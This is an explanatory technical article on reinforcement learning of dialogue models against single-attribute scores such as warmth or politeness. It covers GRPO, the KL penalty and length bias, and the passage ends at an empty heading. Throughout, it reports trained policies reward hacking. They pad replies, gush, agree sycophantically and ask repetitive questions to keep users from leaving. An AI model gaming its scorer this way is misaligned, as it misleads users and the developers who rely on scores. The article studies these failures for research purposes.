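# Reward hacking and trade-offs when dialogue models are trained to raise a single attribute

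## How a dialogue model is trained on a score

A dialogue model is a language model that writes replies in a conversation. After its general training on text, developers often fine-tune it by reinforcement learning. The model produces replies, a scorer gives each reply a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score may represent how much people would like the reply overall, or it may represent a single property, such as politeness, warmth, playfulness, emotional intensity or fit with a fictional persona. A score for a single property is called an attribute score.

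An attribute score leaves out most of what makes a reply good. A polite or warm reply can still be irrelevant or wrong. Training a model on such a score may therefore raise the score while reducing the relevance (how well a reply answers or fits the preceding conversation), accuracy or coherence of its replies.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives reply $y$ to conversation $x$. A frozen copy from before reinforcement learning serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Lambert describes the training loop in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The trainer draws a conversation from a dataset, the policy samples one or more replies, the scorer returns a number $r(x,y)$ for each, and the optimiser makes a small change to $\theta$.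 The loop repeats for thousands of batches or more.

The policy writes a reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the scorer usually scores only the finished text. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that one can therefore treat the whole reply as a single action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the same simplification, in which each prompt gets one reply and one reward and has no link to the next prompt. Under that simplification, a reply that derails the conversation two turns later is penalized only if the scorer gives the reply itself a lower score.

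Three kinds of scorer are common:

- A classifier assigns the reply, or the user's reaction to it, to one of a few labels that each carry a number; *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses +1, 0 and −1 for positive, neutral and negative emotion in a simulated user's next message.
- A preference reward model learns from human choices between pairs of replies, usually on the assumption that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function.
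- An LLM judge is a language model that scores replies, usually by a rubric, meaning written criteria.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on a judge's scores for one value at a time, such as courtesy or supportiveness. Training ran for 1,000 steps on prompts from a pool of 30,823, and the model wrote eight replies to each prompt. The judge received the user's message, one reply and a rubric for the value, and returned a whole number from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1.

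### From scores to an update

The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. Nobody can differentiate a judge's verdict with respect to the policy's parameters, but the policy's own probabilities are differentiable, and the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns the gradient of $J$ into an average over sampled replies. The result is the REINFORCE gradient, here with a baseline $b$:

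$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes reply $y$ more likely. The factor $r - b$ sets how far to move along that direction, and a negative value reverses the move, making $y$ less likely.

Without a baseline, a reward between 0 and 1 would push every sampled reply up, good ones merely harder than bad ones, and the estimate would be noisy. Subtracting $b$ removes much of the noise. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the reply, because

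$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline can be a running average of past rewards or the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues found the second much more effective. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard method, trains another large model to predict the baseline.

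Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without that extra model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics. The policy samples $G$ replies to one prompt, and each reply's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In an invented example, a user writes that their first loaf of bread came out black on the outside and raw in the middle, and asks what went wrong. The designers want the model's replies to be warm. The policy samples four replies, and a judge scores each for warmth from 1 to 5. Each reply's reward is (score − 1)/4.

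| Reply | Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "The oven was too hot. Bake it cooler and longer." | 1 | 0 | −1.67 |
| Consoling: "Oh no, after a whole afternoon of kneading! Every baker has stood over a loaf like that, and it stings each time." | 4 | 0.75 | +0.33 |
| Gushing: "Dear, dear friend! What a truly wonderful question! Sending you the warmest of warm hugs!" | 5 | 1 | +1.00 |
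| Kind and useful: "What a shame, after all that kneading. It's an easy fix, though: the oven was too hot, so turn it down and give the loaf longer." | 4 | 0.75 | +0.33 |

The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.375. The gushing reply therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.375 = 1, and the plain one has an advantage of (0 − 0.625)/0.375 = −1.67. GRPO assigns a reply's advantage to every token in it, so the update makes the plain reply's correct diagnosis less likely along with its cool tone. It also reinforces the consoling reply as strongly as the kind and useful one, although only the latter answers the question.

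If all four replies earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, however poor the replies were, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. Four warm but irrelevant replies with equal scores would go uncorrected. When scores differ only slightly, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference. If the judge had given three replies a 4 and one a 5, the top reply's advantage would have been 1.73. That is more than the gushing reply received above, even though the gushing reply also beat its nearest rival by one point and beat the plain reply by four. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division for a related reason.

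The full GRPO objective adds two brakes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the current probability of reply $i$ divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Trainers may take several gradient steps on one batch, and the clip limits how far those steps push each reply. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value in the courtesy and supportiveness runs, a well-scored reply that has already become 20% more likely gets no further push from that batch. Small changes in one direction can still add up over many batches, and the second brake is there to limit this.

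### The KL penalty

In its plainest form, the objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

The first term rewards a high score. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own replies, of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the policy often gives replies that the reference model would hardly ever give. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the divergence counts against the score. Equivalently, one can subtract $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ from the reward of each sampled reply. Suppose the policy makes each token of a 50-token reply 5% more likely than the reference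 model does. The log ratio is then 50 × log 1.05, or about 2.4. At $\beta$ = 0.04 that reply loses about 0.1 of reward, which is less than half a point on the judge's scale in the bread example. At $\beta$ = 0.001 it loses 0.0024, a hundredth of a point.

Both weights come from real GRPO runs, though neither run trained on dialogue. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 with 64 replies per question, and *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) used 0.001 with four replies per prompt on a number puzzle. The comparison with judge points is also rough for GRPO, which usually applies the penalty outside the reward. The penalty is then weighed against advantages, which are measured in units of the spread of the group's scores, so the same $\beta$ can restrain the model strongly with one scorer and weakly with another.

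The penalty matters because the reference model already writes fluent, mostly relevant replies, and staying near it preserves some of that quality without anyone having to score it. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because training without one degrades coherence. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy that drifts far from its starting point can exploit weaknesses of the reward model. But the penalty is the same for a shift towards kindness as for an equal shift away from the question. The formula for the best policy under this objective, given later, makes this exact. According to Lambert, many developers who train reasoning models against checkable answers now switch the penalty off, but that practice is a poor guide for attribute scores, which have no checkable answer behind them.

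### Trade-off, reward hacking and joint improvement

Suppose the model gave the baker the plain reply before training. Training on warmth could move it towards any of the other three replies, any of which would raise its score.

A move towards the consoling reply is a trade-off, in which a real gain in one wanted property comes with a loss in another. People would agree that the model had become warmer, but the baker would still not know about the oven.

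A move towards the gushing reply is reward hacking. The score rises because the reply is full of things that tend to accompany warmth (endearments, exclamation marks, the word "warm"), but few readers would find it warm. Even if the reply also included the relevant oven advice, it would still be a hack of the warmth score.

With the kind and useful reply, both properties improve or at least neither suffers. Nothing in the mathematics forbids this outcome.

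Telling the three apart requires measuring how warm people find the replies and how relevant the replies are, as well as the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that a rising score can conceal unchanged or worse performance.

*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) describes how agents rewarded for longer conversations can hack the reward by asking repetitive questions and not letting the user leave. In *Echo-N1* (2025), which trained for empathy, a reward model that output only a number led to severe reward hacking, while a judge that generated text before scoring gave stable training. The choice of scorer can therefore decide the outcome even when the target attribute stays the same. Rewarding a value can also have good or bad side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues drew 20 values at random and found that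 training on some, such as self-expression, produced more unwarranted agreement with users than training on the opposite value, while training on others, such as clinical precision and realistic expectations, produced less.

The formal literature defines reward hacking differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares a proxy reward (the measurable reward used in training) with a true reward. It calls the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. This test is strict because a pair fails it if such a change exists, even if training never finds it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets two narrower conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward across the reference policy's behaviour, which makes it a reasonable target, and the policy that maximises the proxy must earn less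 true reward than the reference policy.

Both definitions depend on what one takes the true reward to be. Suppose the plain reply gets 0.1 for warmth, as people judge it, and 1 for relevance, while the consoling reply gets 0.8 and 0.1. If the true reward is warmth alone, the consoling reply is clearly better. If it is warmth plus relevance, the total falls from 1.1 to 0.9, and a policy that shifted from the plain reply to the consoling one would meet the second condition for reward hacking. If relevance counts at half weight, the total rises from 0.6 to 0.85. Much of the disagreement over whether a result is reward hacking seems to be about what the designers wanted. For an attribute score, it is more informative to treat the attribute itself as the true reward and report lost relevance separately. Otherwise "reward hacking" covers both a scorer that people can fool and one that works perfectly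 but measures too little, and these problems need different fixes.

Under the correlation condition in *Correlated Proxies*, a fall in quality after training for warmth does not count as reward hacking if the reference model's warm replies are on the whole no better than its cool ones. In that case, warmth was never a proxy for overall quality, and the designers chose a target other than the one they cared about.

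### What is special about a single attribute

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general problem as compression. What designers want depends on many features of a reply, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but a scorer reduces these to one number, so quite different replies can get the same score. A preference reward model is meant to cover all the features at once. Lambert calls its score at best correlated with how good a chatbot is. Developers usually discover where the correlation fails after the policy has moved there.

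The largest omission from an attribute score is deliberate. Designers who reward politeness know that a polite reply may not answer the question. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another while being worth less to the owner. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two. An attribute score is like the attic-only reward, and its designers know which qualities it leaves out. They can measure one of these, such as relevance, on a fixed set of conversations before training and at every checkpoint, and stop training or change the reward if it drops. Designers who train on a general preference score don't know in advance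 which qualities it omits.

The advantage has limits. The gap between the score and the attribute, as in the gushing reply, is as hard to foresee here as anywhere, and a list of omissions contains only what somebody thought to include. One of the rubrics that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used defines courtesy partly as a reply that "never contradicts or embarrasses the user", but none of their rubrics mentions sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery where the user needed correction. They picked 20 values as likely to encourage sycophancy and compared a policy rewarded for each value with a policy rewarded for its opposite. In all 20 cases, the policy rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately more often, by about three percentage points on average. They could detect this because they had built a separate test for sycophancy.

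## What style, persona and intensity scores measure and miss

Whether an attribute score can penalise an irrelevant reply depends first on what text the scorer receives. Some scorers receive only the reply, while others also receive the conversation or a good reply for comparison, though this extra text helps less than one might expect.

### Scorers that receive only the reply

If a scorer takes only the reply as input, its reward is a function $r(y)$ instead of $r(x,y)$, and the same reply earns the same reward in every conversation. A policy that answered every message with "Thank you so much, what a lovely thought!" would score equally well for politeness whether the user had shared a poem or reported a gas leak. Only the KL penalty would count against this policy. The politeness and emoji classifiers in some early experiments, described later, score only the reply. If a persona scorer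 compares the reply with a character description but not with the user's question, a model playing a retired sailor can score well by reminiscing about the sea when the user asked for the time.

*Echo-N1* includes a direct test of what context adds. Besides its empathy reward, the team wanted a reward for sounding human, so it trained two judges to decide whether a person or a language model had written a reply. One judge received only the reply, and the other also received the conversation. On held-out examples, the judge without context was right 90.8% of the time and the judge with context 89.5%. On "hard negatives", strange replies that a policy had learned to write while exploiting an earlier judge, the judge without context was right 90.6% of the time and the judge with context 31.3%.

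The judge without context did better on both tests, but it led to severe reward hacking when the team used it for training. The policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences that did not follow from the conversation. The team found only the judge with context usable. Accuracy on a fixed test set is evidently a poor guide to how well a judge will score the new kinds of replies that a policy discovers during training.

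A judge can also receive the conversation but largely ignore it. To prevent this, the *Echo-N1* team replaced the last reply in human dialogues with a model's. It also swapped the final user messages of two dialogues but kept the replies, so that a fluent reply no longer fitted what came before it.

### Judges with a real reply for comparison

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict what people will say next. Their judge compared the model's replies with the reply a real person had written at that point, which a judge of warmth or playfulness never has. Policy and judge were both Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and the training data were 76,052 examples cut from everyday conversations written by people. For each conversation, the policy wrote 16 candidate replies. The judge gave each candidate two scores from 0 to 1,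 one for similarity in meaning to the real reply and one for completeness, meaning whether it kept all the relevant information in the real reply. The sum of the two scores was the reward for GRPO. One version of the policy reasoned in writing before it replied, and another replied directly.

The reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and about 1.8 with it. Two people then compared the models' replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. The original model had a win rate of 36.5%, while neither judge-trained model won any comparisons. A model that learned to imitate the real replies reached 47.25%, so a model this small could do the task.

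The model's average log-probability for real human replies also fell, from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it. This agrees with the human comparisons, but it is weaker evidence of damage because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on fewer replies even when it goes well.

The policies learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details of the conversation, ask needless clarifying questions and copy recent turns word for word. Some replies offered several alternatives in parentheses. The completeness criterion probably explains part of this, because it checks whether the right information is present and doesn't penalize anything else in the reply. A long reply, or one that hedges between several answers, has more chances to include what the real person said. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the policy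 learned others.

All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use in training. The small judge had seemed like an adequate substitute because its scores on 100 samples correlated above 0.5 with the stronger model's on both criteria.

Even a stronger judge may not score style reliably. Gandhi and colleagues also considered rewarding stylistic match, but dropped it after Claude Opus 4.5's style scores correlated at only 0.35 with human ratings on 50 samples. The correlations for similarity and completeness were both above 0.5. The style figure is imprecise with so few samples, but it is a poor basis for training on a style score alone.

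### A preference model trained for empathy

Developers can also train a reward model on pairs of replies, with the more empathetic reply in each pair labeled as preferred. The reward model learns whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected ones, and empathy may be only part of that.

The scalar reward model in *Echo-N1* was WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same preference pairs as the paper's generative judge. WorldPM picked the better reply in 98.0% of test pairs, compared with 93.3% for the generative judge, and in 78.3% compared with 69.0% when the replies came from an unfamiliar source. These figures slightly overstate WorldPM's lead, because the generative judge had to choose correctly with the two replies shown in both orders.

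WorldPM's advantage did not help in training. Within a few steps, the policy's replies grew to the maximum length as the reward rose. The team traced this to the preference data, where it had kept only high-scoring replies as the chosen ones, and these were usually longer than the rejected ones. When the team checked by hand, the longer replies were often better. Length was a good sign of quality in replies that had not been padded, but it stopped being reliable once the policy began to pad.

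The team tried two changes to the way it used WorldPM. The first was to compare each reply with a reference answer, a fixed good reply to the same message (unrelated to the reference model). The reward became the estimated probability that the policy's reply was better, which under the usual preference formula is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{answer}})\big).$$

The first change delayed reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The second change, rounding the probability to a win or a loss, also delayed it.

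The formula may explain this. A reply whose raw score is 2 points above the reference answer's has a win probability of 0.88, and one that is 4 points above has 0.98, so padding that raises the lead from 2 points to 4 adds only 0.10 to the reward. GRPO's division by the spread of scores can magnify even that difference, but rounding removes it by counting both replies as wins. A reply that beats the reference answer only by being longer still earns the full reward, so it makes sense that the changes delayed the problem without solving it.

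Training with the generative judge was stable, but this does not clearly show that writing out reasoning before a verdict protects against reward hacking. The judge also used reference answers and win-or-lose verdicts from the start, and it ran alongside the human-likeness reward. Each of these may have contributed to the stability.

### Length and formatting

The same bias appears in general preference models. Lambert attributes it to the people who supply the preferences, since longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. According to *A Long Way to Go* (2023), researchers had noticed for years that replies grew longer after training on human preferences, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Length is one of several surface features that can raise a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026)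 also lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, of which the gushing reply to the baker has three.

Recent reward models still have the problem. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of chatbot replies in which people had preferred the shorter reply and the longer one was at least as heavily formatted. The models agreed with people in only 20% to 51% of these pairs, with a mean of 33%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because the researchers chose pairs in which style and preference conflict, these results measure accuracy in the cases that matter if a policy starts to pad its replies, rather than ordinary accuracy.

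Liu and colleagues also trained two small models by GRPO on one of the worst of these reward models. Qwen3-4B's average reply grew from 274 to 331 words, but its quality score, given by Claude Sonnet 5 on a ten-point scale, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29. After they edited the reward model to depend less on length and other surface features, the same training produced replies that averaged 285 words and scored 4.53. For Llama 3.2 3B, the edit shortened the replies but quality stayed at about 4.0, the same as with the unedited reward model, so the padding had apparently done little harm beyond making the replies longer to read.

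Some newer reward models penalise long answers too heavily. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. It compared correct answers of about 170 words, the same answers stretched to about 480 words, and wrong answers of about 180 words. An older model gave the stretched answers an undue advantage over the wrong ones. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, penalised the stretched answers so much that they more often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

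One of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, penalised wordy mathematics, but its scores rose with length on a broad benchmark (rank correlation 0.27). The correlation alone does not prove a bias, because longer replies on that benchmark may deserve higher scores. The effect of length depends on the kind of conversation, so a check on one kind may miss it on another.

All five models also gave hedged answers lower scores. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. Scores from a reward model that favours confident prose are a poor measure of tactful or tentative style.

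A simple length penalty can move the problem elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B by GRPO on the reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the reply. They ran four random seeds each with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened replies as intended, but the policy expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

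### ODIN's attempt to separate length from quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove length while training the reward model. Their model has two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. The sum of the two has to predict which reply people chose, while an added loss pushes the outputs apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, n)\big| - \rho(r^L, n).$$

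Here $\rho$ is the correlation with reply length $n$ across a batch. Minimising the loss drives the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. A further term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal. The length score therefore captures the part of people's choices that length explains, and the researchers discard this score before reinforcement learning.

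ODIN cut the rank correlation between reward and length, its target, from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students who compared policies at similar reply lengths preferred those trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

The accuracy figures are less reassuring when broken down by reply length. Where people had chosen the shorter reply, the ordinary reward model matched their choice 39.3% of the time and ODIN 45.4%, both below the 50% expected by chance. People chose the longer reply in the other 66% of test pairs. Together with the accuracies on those pairs, these figures imply that the ordinary model picked the longer reply in about 78% of all pairs and ODIN in about 73%.

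The near-zero correlation is compatible with the remaining bias towards long replies because the correlation pools replies to different prompts. Longer replies to the same prompt can still tend to score higher, and GRPO only compares replies to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues raise the same objection to other length corrections that rely on pooled statistics.

To use ODIN, someone must also identify the unwanted feature and measure it. Google DeepMind researchers pointed this out when they presented a later method meant to handle more than a single, observed artefact.

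### How much of a trait is enough

Developers aren't aiming for longer responses, but they do want the model to show more of an attribute such as warmth or emotional intensity. The score for such an attribute usually doesn't fall when a response has too much of it.

Classifiers make this worse because their output measures confidence that an attribute is present, not how much of it there is. Suppose a simple classifier calculates the log-odds that a reply is polite by adding 1 for every "thank you". One "thank you" gives a probability of 0.73 and three give 0.95. The higher number means more confidence that people would label the reply polite. It doesn't measure whether they would find the third "thank you" polite or odd, yet a policy trained on that probability gets a higher reward for writing it. A judge's 1-to-5 scale at least has a maximum score, but if 5 means "extremely warm", the policy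 gets the highest reward for extreme warmth.

People seem to prefer chatbots with a moderate amount of personality. *Vibe Check* (2025) compared chatbots that expressed a personality at low, medium and high levels while helping with a task. The median likeability rating was 4.0 for low, 4.8 for medium and 4.3 for high. Medium also scored higher than low on trust, enjoyment and three other measures. Medium was clearly better than high only on likeability; for perceived intelligence, the difference (p = .039) did not meet the study's corrected threshold of .017. The evidence that medium is better than low is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better than high.

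The right emotional intensity also depends on the occasion. *Towards Understanding Emotional Intelligence for Behavior Change Chatbots* (2019) reports a user study of an emotionally expressive chatbot. Participants generally liked the bot but found its sympathy for minor sadness needlessly exaggerated. Extraverts liked the bot more than introverts did.

An obvious repair is to reward closeness to a target. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) measures control of a trait by how far the text lands from a requested level, and reports relevance separately. As a training reward this would be

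$$r(x,y) = -\,\big|s(x,y) - t(x)\big|,$$

where $s$ is the measured intensity and $t$ the intended one. Overshooting now costs as much as falling short.

Choosing $t$ is then difficult. A single value for all conversations would rule out the worst gushing, but it would still be too warm for someone asking the time or too cool for someone in mourning. The wording used to request a level matters too. The same study found that one fixed set of modifiers, such as "a little bit" and "extremely", controlled intensity much less accurately than modifiers selected for each attribute.

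Asking users what they like may not settle the matter either. *Echo-N1* argues that someone who says they like enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical ones when under stress, and that a reply can feel natural to an expressive person and intrusive to a reserved one. Its empathy judge therefore infers what the user needs from the conversation before scoring a reply. This makes the target depend on $x$, as it should, but it also relies on the judge's guess.

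## Why raising one score can lower relevance

Training on a score that ignores relevance does not directly reward or penalize relevance. Its effect on relevance depends on whether the reference model's higher-scoring replies are also its more relevant ones, and on how far training moves the model from the reference. For the objective with a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the exact relationship.

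### The policy that training aims for

For a single conversation $x$, the objective is

$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the trainer could choose any distribution over replies, including ones that no real network could produce. The best choice turns out to be

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

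where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into $F$ cancels the reference model and leaves

$$F(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique best policy.

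Comparing two replies removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\beta(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

Relevance can affect this ratio only through the reference model's probabilities, unless the score happens to reflect it. If two replies have the same reference probability and the same score, they end up with the same probability after training, even if only one answers the question. In this sense, the KL penalty treats a shift towards kindness like an equal shift away from the question.

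### When relevance rises and when it falls

The exponential factor also determines what happens to every property that the score leaves out. Write $w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$ for the number by which training multiplies a reply's probability. Its average under the reference model is 1. For any other property $q$, such as relevance, the average after training is therefore the reference model's average of $w \cdot q$, and the change is

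$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[q] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[q] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,q] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[q] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(q, w).$$

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Relevance falls only if it has a negative covariance with the weight $w$, that is, if the replies that training favours are on balance less relevant than the ones they replace. The score itself cannot fall, because $w$ rises with the score.

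In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot how to get a refund for a broken lamp, and the designers want the chatbot to be cheerful. The reference model has four possible replies. (In a real model, each could stand for a large family of similar replies.)

| Reply | Reference probability | Cheerfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt: "Refunds are under Orders in your account." | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
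| Friendly: "Happy to help! Open Orders, choose the lamp and press Refund. The money should reach you within five days." | 0.38 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Breezy: "No worries at all! Refunds are a doddle and we love putting things right!" | 0.019 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gleeful: "Yay! What a gorgeous day to be shopping for lamps!" | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0 |

The formula gives the best policy for each value of $\beta$ when cheerfulness is the reward:

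| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Mean cheerfulness | Mean relevance | Probability of friendly reply | Probability of gleeful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.364 | 0.770 | 0.380 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.451 | 0.797 | 0.559 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.563 | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.648 | 0.093 |
| 0.05 | 4.88 | 0.918 | 0.172 | 0.086 | 0.678 |

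Under a strong penalty, training mostly replaces the curt reply with the friendly one, which is both more cheerful and more relevant. Mean relevance peaks at about 0.81 when $\beta$ is near 0.25. Below that, the two emptier replies start to displace the friendly one. The gleeful reply beats the friendly one by 0.4 on cheerfulness but starts out 380 times less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential factor is $e^4$, or about 55, so the gleeful reply is still seven times less likely. At $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is $e^8$, or about 2,981, and the gleeful reply is nearly eight times more likely. Mean cheerfulness keeps rising as $\beta$ falls, so the cheerfulness score doesn't show where relevance starts to drop.

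These values of $\beta$ suit a score between 0 and 1. They do not carry over directly to GRPO, because of how it rescales rewards.

### Why the direction can change during training

The turning point has a simple description. As $1/\beta$ increases, mean relevance changes at a rate equal to the covariance between relevance and the score under the policy reached so far:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[q] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(q, r).$$

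In the refund example, this covariance is +0.015 under the reference model and −0.006 at $\beta = 0.2$. Cheerier replies tend to be more relevant at first because the main alternative to the friendly reply is the curt one. Once the curt reply is rare, the main alternatives are cheerier than the friendly reply but less relevant.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive the matching law for a single small training step. If the step has size $\eta$, any other objective changes by about $\eta$ times its covariance with the training score under the current policy, averaged over prompts. They note that the sign can flip as the policy changes, so an objective may improve early in training and decline later. They also show that the law still holds with the clipping in PPO and GRPO, provided the clipping removes little enough of the update.

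Each idealised training step multiplies a reply's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales. After $t$ steps the factor is $e^{t\eta r}$, the same as for the KL-penalised optimum with $\beta = 1/(t\eta)$. Training for longer without a KL penalty therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

Whether raising one score lowers relevance depends on how the two covary within each conversation. Suppose a chatbot is cheerful and relevant on easy questions but neither on hard ones. Cheerfulness and relevance will correlate positively across all its replies. But if the cheerier reply to any given question tends to be vaguer, training on cheerfulness will still lower relevance. An average over conversations can also hide opposite effects, for example if cheerfulness is associated with more helpful replies to refund requests but less helpful replies to complaints about a funeral order.

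### Forecasting the loss, and its limits

A developer can estimate the covariance before any training because it uses only the reference model. The developer samples replies from that model, scores each for cheerfulness and relevance, and averages the relevance scores with weights proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. In tests on summarisation and safety prompts, Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed fewer than a thousand replies per prompt for their estimates of the reward gain to settle, but more when $\beta$ was small.

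The refund example shows why forecasts are least reliable when the penalty is light (small $\beta$), which is also where the largest losses occur. A sample of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of missing the gleeful reply. If it did, and the other replies appeared in their true proportions, the forecast for mean relevance at $\beta = 0.05$ would be 0.53, while the correct value is 0.17.

In the same tests, PPO and GRPO fell well short of the formula's theoretical maximum reward at every KL divergence, even after an extensive search over training settings. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close to the maximum. Part of a GRPO policy's distance from the reference model therefore comes from changes that were not needed to reach its score. The formula doesn't show whether those changes help or harm relevance.

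### What a lighter penalty does to scoring errors

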